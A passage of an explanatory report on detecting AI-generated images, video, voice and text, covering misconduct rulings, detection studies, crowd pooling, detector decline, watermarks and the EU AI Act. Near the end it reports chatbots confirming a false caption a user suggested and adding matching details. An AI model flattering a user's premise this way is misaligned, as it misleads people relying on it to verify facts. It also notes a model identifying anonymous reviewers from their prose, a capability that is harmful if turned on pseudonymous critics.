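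None of these accusations against novelists has led to a published finding. Sweden's national committee on research misconduct did, however, rule on a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. Her book *The AI Paradox* faced allegations of invented references and other signs of AI use. She denied that the references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". The committee dismissed the case, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

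A misconduct committee decides whether someone broke the rules of research, so a dismissal doesn't prove that a writer never used AI. Still, it gives Dignum an official outcome to point to. The charge against her was also easier to answer than the one against Ballard. An author accused of inventing a reference can produce the work she meant to cite and show that a title or page number was wrong, but an author accused of writing like a chatbot can't point to anything equivalent in the published text.

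In a similar procedure in Denmark, however, Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen, was found guilty of research misconduct for putting fictitious AI-generated passages and references into a manuscript. University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* calls the ruling the first of its kind. It makes the Swedish dismissal a little more reassuring, since it suggests that such bodies do not clear everyone.

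Some accused people can clear themselves without a committee if they have kept the right files. Erfan Kouchari, the photographer accused of faking pictures of strike victims in Tehran, could publish his originals, and another photographer had recorded the same scene. A novelist works alone, so no one else has an independent record of how a chapter was written.

### Defending a book in private and in public

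A novelist's nearest equivalent to an original file is the manuscript's history. Plagiarism Today recommends writing in software that records each version, and keeping notes and research. A version history might show a chapter growing over several weeks, with false starts and deletions, or 3,000 finished words pasted in at once. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a dishonest author could slowly retype a chatbot's text and an honest one could paste in a chapter written elsewhere. In Ballard's case, the history might still be very informative, because it could show whether the prose changed when the edited file came back.

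In a publisher's inquiry, an author can hand over these records in confidence, along with emails to and from a freelance editor. The publisher's staff can question her, ask for a sample of new writing or discuss why a scene is written as it is. They know the contract and can tell a breach from a misunderstanding. But the publisher also has money and a reputation at stake, and it can cancel a book because it has become hard to sell, without deciding whether the accusation is true. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that Hachette's decision reflected market demand more than ethical principle. It is unclear from Hachette's brief statements whether it asked Ballard for drafts or gave her a chance to answer specific findings. An author who thinks the decision is unfair may have no way to challenge it except a lawsuit.

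In an online campaign, everyone can see the evidence, including the accused. Readers quoted passages from *Shy Girl* that anyone could look up, whereas Hachette's reasons are private. Defenders can also join in, as they did for Wolfe. But an author who replies has to persuade thousands of strangers, with no agreed standard of proof and no one who can declare the matter closed. Publishing drafts would expose unfinished work to the same readers, who could search it for more similes to cite as evidence. Silence looks like an admission, even when a lawyer has advised it. Ballard has taken her social media accounts offline, and McIlroy wrote that Hachette had cancelled her "without a chance to defend herself in the court of public opinion".

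Crowd scrutiny and institutional review also affect each other. Falade's contract ended after private questions, but news of this led to a public accusation that he is still answering. A public campaign can also push a publisher into a decision before its inquiry has a clear result. Novelists have no counterpart to the Swedish committee, which could receive a manuscript's history in confidence and publish a reasoned finding. If Ballard's legal action reaches court, a judge may be able to order the people involved to produce the drafts and messages that would show who used AI on the book.

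## Tests of people, crowds and software as fakes improve

Nobody has publicly established how much of *Shy Girl* came from AI, so nobody can measure how accurate its accusers were. In a controlled test, researchers know where every item came from, so they can report both a detection rate and a false positive rate.

### People judging on their own

In an influential early test by Groh and colleagues in 2022, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then after seeing the verdict of a program that was right about 65% of the time (*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, 2025). Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, summarise the result as a tie between people and program. Seeing the program's verdict could improve people's judgments, but it could also mislead them when the program was wrong. In 2024,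 Diel and colleagues published a meta-analysis of many such experiments. According to Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, it found that people's accuracy was often close to chance and that they recognised fake videos less reliably than genuine ones.

Many of those fakes swapped one face for another, whereas current generators can make whole scenes. Results with newer images depend heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, had 1,664 adults judge a mix of real portrait photographs and AI versions made in July 2025. Participants were right 85.2% of the time, and older people did worse, especially on phones. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult images, and 165 people were right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

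Video is harder to judge. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used nine generators to make fake versions of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, each starting from the first frame of the real clip. Twenty reviewers judged the real and fake clips, with three reviewers per video. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) showed 87 people 36 clips, half of them real. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 225 volunteers, nearly all undergraduates, labelled 22 clips.

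In text, experience with AI matters a great deal. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to read articles, half of them written by AI. Four of the nine never used AI for writing, and five used it often. The table shows their results on the first 60 articles, along with the video tests and the portrait figures as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, later broke them down:

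| Material | Judges | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits (Kim and colleagues) | 1,667 | 85% | 14% |
| Crisis videos (Liang and colleagues) | 20 | 60% | 23% |
| AI clips of three kinds (*Synthetic Realities*) | 87 | 57% | 36% |
| Manipulated clips (*Reality Perception Gap*) | 225 | 45% | 33% |
| Articles, judges who don't write with AI (Russell and colleagues) | 4 | 57% | 52% |
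| Articles, judges who often write with AI (Russell and colleagues) | 5 | 93% | 3% |

Detection rates vary widely between generators. Liang and colleagues' reviewers recognised 76% of the videos from OmniWeaving, a generator that anyone can download, but only 41% of those from the commercial Seedance 2.0. All 20 reviewers did worse on the commercial generators than on the downloadable ones. A determined deceiver can pick the best generator available, so 41% is probably a better guide than the 60% average to how often people will recognise the fakes.

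People also mistook real footage for fake, mislabeling roughly a quarter to a third of the real clips in all three video tests. The rate for real crisis footage was 23%, which makes the doubts about the pictures from Minab less surprising.

Participants in these tests know that some items are fake, which makes them suspicious. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), an experiment with more than 15,000 people, participants began by calling 63% of the pictures fake, and this bias shrank after a few images. People scrolling through a feed have no such warning, so they probably catch fewer fakes than these figures suggest. Readers of r/changemyview awarded deltas to AI comments without publicly questioning any of the comments.

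People also often fail to recognise synthetic voices. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reports that 529 English and Mandarin speakers classified genuine and synthetic speech correctly in 73% of trials. In a later test with clones of more than 200 voices, listeners recognised a recording as AI only about 60% of the time, and they judged a clone and the original to be the same person in about 80% of trials. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners who judged 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls scored below chance. They relied on hesitations and emotional tone, which current voice generators can imitate.

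Practice makes people a little better at telling AI images from real ones. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people who had seen a few labelled examples caught 56% of AI images instead of 42%, and they also became slightly better at accepting real ones. A 30-minute lesson with 50 AI-generated pictures and seven real ones similarly improved both skills among American intelligence analysts in 2024, according to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026). However, such lessons teach people to spot the flaws of that year's generators, and these clues become outdated, as with the sixth finger that misled people about Netanyahu.

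### When pooling judgments helps

A crowd has many judges, and under the right conditions many mediocre judges make a good one. Suppose that 25 people judge an item independently and that each is right with probability p. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(25, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(25 − k), summed over k from 13 to 25,

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 25. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 31% of the time. Pooling exaggerates whatever tendency the individuals have. For Seedance's videos, with a detection rate of 41%, a majority of 25 such reviewers would catch about 17%.

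Soprano and colleagues tested pooling on real judgments. They took 48 short videos from each of two collections of deepfakes, 12 genuine and 36 manipulated, and paid ten people to judge each one. They counted a video as fake if at least six of the ten said so. The last column applies the formula above to ten independent judges:

| | One person | Majority of ten | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, first collection | 45% | 28% | 27% |
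| Fakes caught, second collection | 63% | 56% | 71% |
| Genuine videos wrongly flagged, each collection | 22.5% | 8% | 1% |

In the first collection, pooling lowered the detection rate, as the formula predicts when judges are usually wrong about fakes. In the second, the formula predicted that pooling would raise the detection rate, but it fell because the judges tended to miss the same videos. They did worst when the deceiver had changed both sound and picture. The 8% false accusation rate is rough because it represents one genuine video in 12, but false accusations clearly fell.

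Majority voting is a poor way to combine these judgments, because people called only 45% of the fakes in the first collection fake. But they called 22.5% of the genuine videos fake, so a lower threshold can still help tell the two apart. If 25 independent people judged videos at those rates, flagging a video once nine of them called it fake would catch about 87% of the fakes and wrongly flag about 9% of the genuine ones. The threshold has to come from earlier cases with known answers, and it would need adjusting as generators improve or people grow more suspicious.

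The 2023 speech study *Warning* found that averaging listeners' verdicts improved detection. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen fake is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording. A score of 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Individual listeners scored about 74%, and the crowd's averaged verdicts scored about 95%, similar to a detector trained on the same kind of recordings.

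All of these calculations assume that the judges make their mistakes independently. If people rely on the same clue, they go wrong together. Statisticians express this with a correlation ρ between any two judgments, and n correlated judges are then worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an invented ρ of 0.2, 25 judges are worth about four, and even a million are worth no more than five. This is why the thousands of people who inspected Netanyahu's videos for odd frames added so little to the first few.

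Liang and colleagues' data show how strongly reviewers' errors can be correlated. Of 16,038 generated videos, 1,080 fooled all three of their reviewers. The researchers gave those to two more people, who also did not know where the videos came from. Reviewers in general mistook 34% of the fakes for real, so if their errors were independent, both new reviewers would have accepted about 12% of the 1,080. Both accepted 633, or 59%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would do little to catch these videos.

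Combining several programs has the same problem, because they can make the same mistakes. Schnell recounts a test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven AI-text detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and all seven flagged the same 18. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three at most. A teacher who ran one of those 18 essays through all seven detectors could have felt certain, wrongly, that it was AI-generated.

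Judgments also stop being independent when people copy each other, which is a risk on r/RealOrAI, where members see each other's comments. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) compared the forum's collective verdicts with the true answers for 285 posts and found that 72.3% were right. The forum caught 80% of the AI posts but called 55 of the 166 real ones AI, a false positive rate of 33%. Its odds of misjudging a real post rose by about 16% a month over the year, while its accuracy on AI posts improved at a similar pace, so members seem to have become more suspicious of all posts rather than better at telling real from AI.

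In a discussion, unlike a poll, one person's good evidence can reach the others. Only 3.9% of the comments that gave reasons cited an outside source, such as a reverse image search result, but 20.6% of the automated summaries of whole discussions mentioned such evidence. A link that settles the matter is useful even when people copy it from one another, unlike a copied verdict. Discussions in which exactly three people gave reasons were right 45% of the time, compared with 85% for those with four or more, though only 27 discussions had that many.

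The best example of pooling is Russell and colleagues' study of five frequent AI users, whose majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles. One of the five caught just 17% of the articles written by o1-pro, a model that came out during the study, and none of those that the researchers had instructed it to disguise as human writing. That judge trusted informal language as a sign of a human author. The others looked at different things, and the majority still caught 97% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and all of the disguised ones. Judges like these could be valuable to a publisher, but a random group of readers will probably contain few of them.

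### Detectors for images and video

Chrysidis and colleagues, who built the CONVEX dataset from Community Notes, also used it to test software. They ran three specialised detectors and three general AI models on 10,866 AI images posted on X between 2023 and 2025, and on the same number of miscaptioned photographs from the same years. RINE, one of the specialised detectors, caught 74.7% of the AI images from early 2023 but 39.3% of those from late 2025. The other systems also declined, some less steeply. False positive rates stayed roughly level.

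The most accurate system overall was a general model, GPT-5-mini, with a detection rate of 55% and a false positive rate of 15%. In this test, where half of the pictures were fake, 79% of its accusations were right. If only 1% of the pictures on a site were fake, its precision would be

(0.01 × 0.55) / (0.01 × 0.55 + 0.99 × 0.15) ≈ 3.6%,

so about 27 of every 28 pictures it flagged would be genuine. A contributor who cites such a verdict in a note is citing weak evidence unless there was already a good reason to doubt the picture.

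CONVEX's labels contain some errors, and it leaves out AI images that no contributor noticed. Software may also find those images harder to detect, so the true detection rates could be even lower.

More recent tests confirm that detectors become outdated quickly. *AIGI-26* (2026) ran 15 published image detectors, as released, on the output of 26 modern generators. Most did no better than chance, and three missed at least 99.8% of the AI images. Retraining on new images helps, but a retrained detector can still fail on a different dataset. One that the researchers retrained caught 92% of the AI images in a second dataset but also flagged 86% of the real ones as AI.

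Better training seems to slow the decline. The detector FOX, described in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), had an average AUC of 96.1% across 33 generators and 93.4% on the 14 newest, all of which became public after the researchers' validation images came out. Image detection can still work, but detectors need regular updates. A news desk that bought one in 2024 and never updated it may be worse off than if it had none, since a clean result can be falsely reassuring.

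General AI models have an advantage here because they can use general knowledge of the world. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) collected forgeries that were already circulating online, many of them real photographs with a small AI edit. General models caught 52% on average and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine photographs, and the specialised systems did worse on both measures. One picture showed the Hollywood sign in a wildfire. The model Kimi flagged it, partly because the sign had survived the fire. A GPT model accepted it because the lighting and terrain were consistent with a real fire.

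The newest models can outperform most people, at least on portraits. Kim and colleagues gave the pictures from their human study to 19 AI models. None of the 14 they tested in June 2026 clearly beat adults in their twenties, who averaged 88.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8% a month later. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol caught 87% and wrongly flagged about 1.5%. If 1% of portraits were fake, about 4% of those Claude Fable 5 flagged would be fake, compared with 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that difference comes from the false positive rates. The fakes were also a year old by then, and changing the four labelled examples given to the models beforehand altered many of their answers.

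Video detectors perform worse. Liang and colleagues tested seven conventional detectors that had scored between 68% and 99% AUC on older public collections. On the crisis videos, their average AUC for each generator was between 44% and 57%, about the level of guessing. Detection also depends on how the clip was made. Newer detectors built on AI language models caught 70.5% of the clips that the generator Wan 2.2 made from a text description alone, 42.7% of those it made from a real first frame, and 28.3% of those it made from real first and last frames. A clip that starts from a real photograph may also pass the investigator's check of the location, because it shows a real street.

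Sharing a video removes much of the evidence that detection software looks for. Liang and colleagues imitated what happens to clips as they travel between platforms by compressing them again, halving their width and height, cutting the frame rate and adding a news badge. The newer detectors caught 46% of the clips before this processing and 1.4% after it. Viewers on X usually see clips that have been processed this way, so a platform that wants to use detectors should run them on the first upload.

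### Detectors for text

Software for detecting AI text has improved a great deal. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested general AI models and trained detectors on 36,427 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram's latest detector each caught 97% of the wholly AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the paper finds that general models can match the company's detector at a fraction of the price.

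With Gemini's false positive rate of 0.01%, precision would be about 99% even if only 1% of texts were AI-written. The false positive rate may be higher on new writing. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram considered human, and at that rate precision would be about 66%. Some of those articles may contain AI text, so 66% may be too low. Even 66% is far higher than the 3.6% for images, and Gemini flagged human writing far less often than the detectors that flagged most of the non-native speakers' essays.

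Schnell's limit on text detection, described at the start, still holds, but AI writing is evidently not yet close enough to human writing for the limit to matter. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), however, 1,054 people who judged news texts could not distinguish AI from human writing at all.

Text that mixes human and AI work remains difficult to classify. When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose, the best model recognised the AI's part in 81% of cases. In one collection of these texts, the lightest edits changed about 2% of the words. A publisher with a 5% limit on AI text would need to know how its detector defines AI text. A text's apparent date can also mislead models. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it seemed to predate chatbots. On AI-written prose based on human ideas, it was right 80% of the time overall, but only 35% of the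 time when it used that argument.

Public opinion has not kept up with improvements in the software. A writer whose story went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of AI use in May 2026, but was later cleared of misconduct. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. Desai and colleagues think Granta was only a few months too early.

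The same ability threatens the anonymity of the people who do the checking. From a single text, and without searching the web, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from 2020 that had never been public. It also identified the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. It can probably name only people whose writing was in its training data, and models almost never identified authors they reported as unfamiliar. Sleuths who publish a lot under their own names and comment on PubPeer under a pseudonym should probably assume that a determined author could identify them.

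### Checks that do not rely on appearance

Some checks examine where an item came from rather than how it looks. Content Credentials, a standard developed by a coalition of technology and media companies, is the best-known system for recording provenance. A camera, editing program or AI generator attaches a record to the file showing what made it and what later changed. A cryptographic signature lets anyone with the right software check whether the record has been tampered with.

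This evidence doesn't weaken as generators improve, but it is easily lost. Elmas points out that social media platforms often strip such data from files, and that the system works only if camera makers, software companies and platforms adopt it widely. Many items online therefore carry no record, and taking a screenshot discards any record there was. A valid record also doesn't show whether the caption is accurate, so the miscaptioned photographs and videos that make up most of CONVEX could all have had one.

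An invisible watermark, like the one that exposed the fake schoolbag from Minab, is part of the picture itself and can survive a screenshot. Attackers can defeat marks too. Elmas cites research in which more than 80% of attempts to remove or forge the fingerprints of AI generators succeeded when the attacker knew how the system worked. Forgery is more worrying than removal, because someone could discredit a genuine photograph by putting an AI mark on it.

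Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators of images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. The marks must be as reliable and robust as is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, although lawmakers planned to allow some extra time for generators already on the market. Whoever publishes the content has a separate duty to show people a visible label.

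Marking will expose careless or honest users of AI more often than determined deceivers, who can choose a generator that adds no mark. If a share m of the fakes in circulation still have a readable mark, finding none multiplies the odds that an item is fake by 1 − m, so when m is 20%, the odds fall by only a fifth. If nearly all fakes carried a readable mark, a missing one would be strong evidence that an item was genuine, and the few unmarked fakes would be more convincing than they are now.

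Original files and raw data, such as Erfan Kouchari's unedited photographs and the logs behind the FARS papers, are harder to fake convincingly than a finished photograph or paper, but most peer reviewers and readers never see them.

Asking the source works when somebody knows the answer, as the Scottish councillor did, and investigators can reach them, which was rarely possible with witnesses in Iran. It also takes time, so investigators are tempted to have a chatbot reason about the context. WITNESS staff, writing for the Reuters Institute, found that chatbots often elaborate on a story instead of checking it. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when they asked a neutral question. When they said they had read that it showed the fires in Los Angeles, Gemini confirmed the claim and added matching details. ChatGPT and Gemini both treated an AI-generated picture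 of Times Square as genuine and described its landmarks. Grok misidentified a real photograph of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor during the Los Angeles protests as one from Afghanistan in 2021. A reverse image search would have found the picture, which the San Francisco Chronicle had published.
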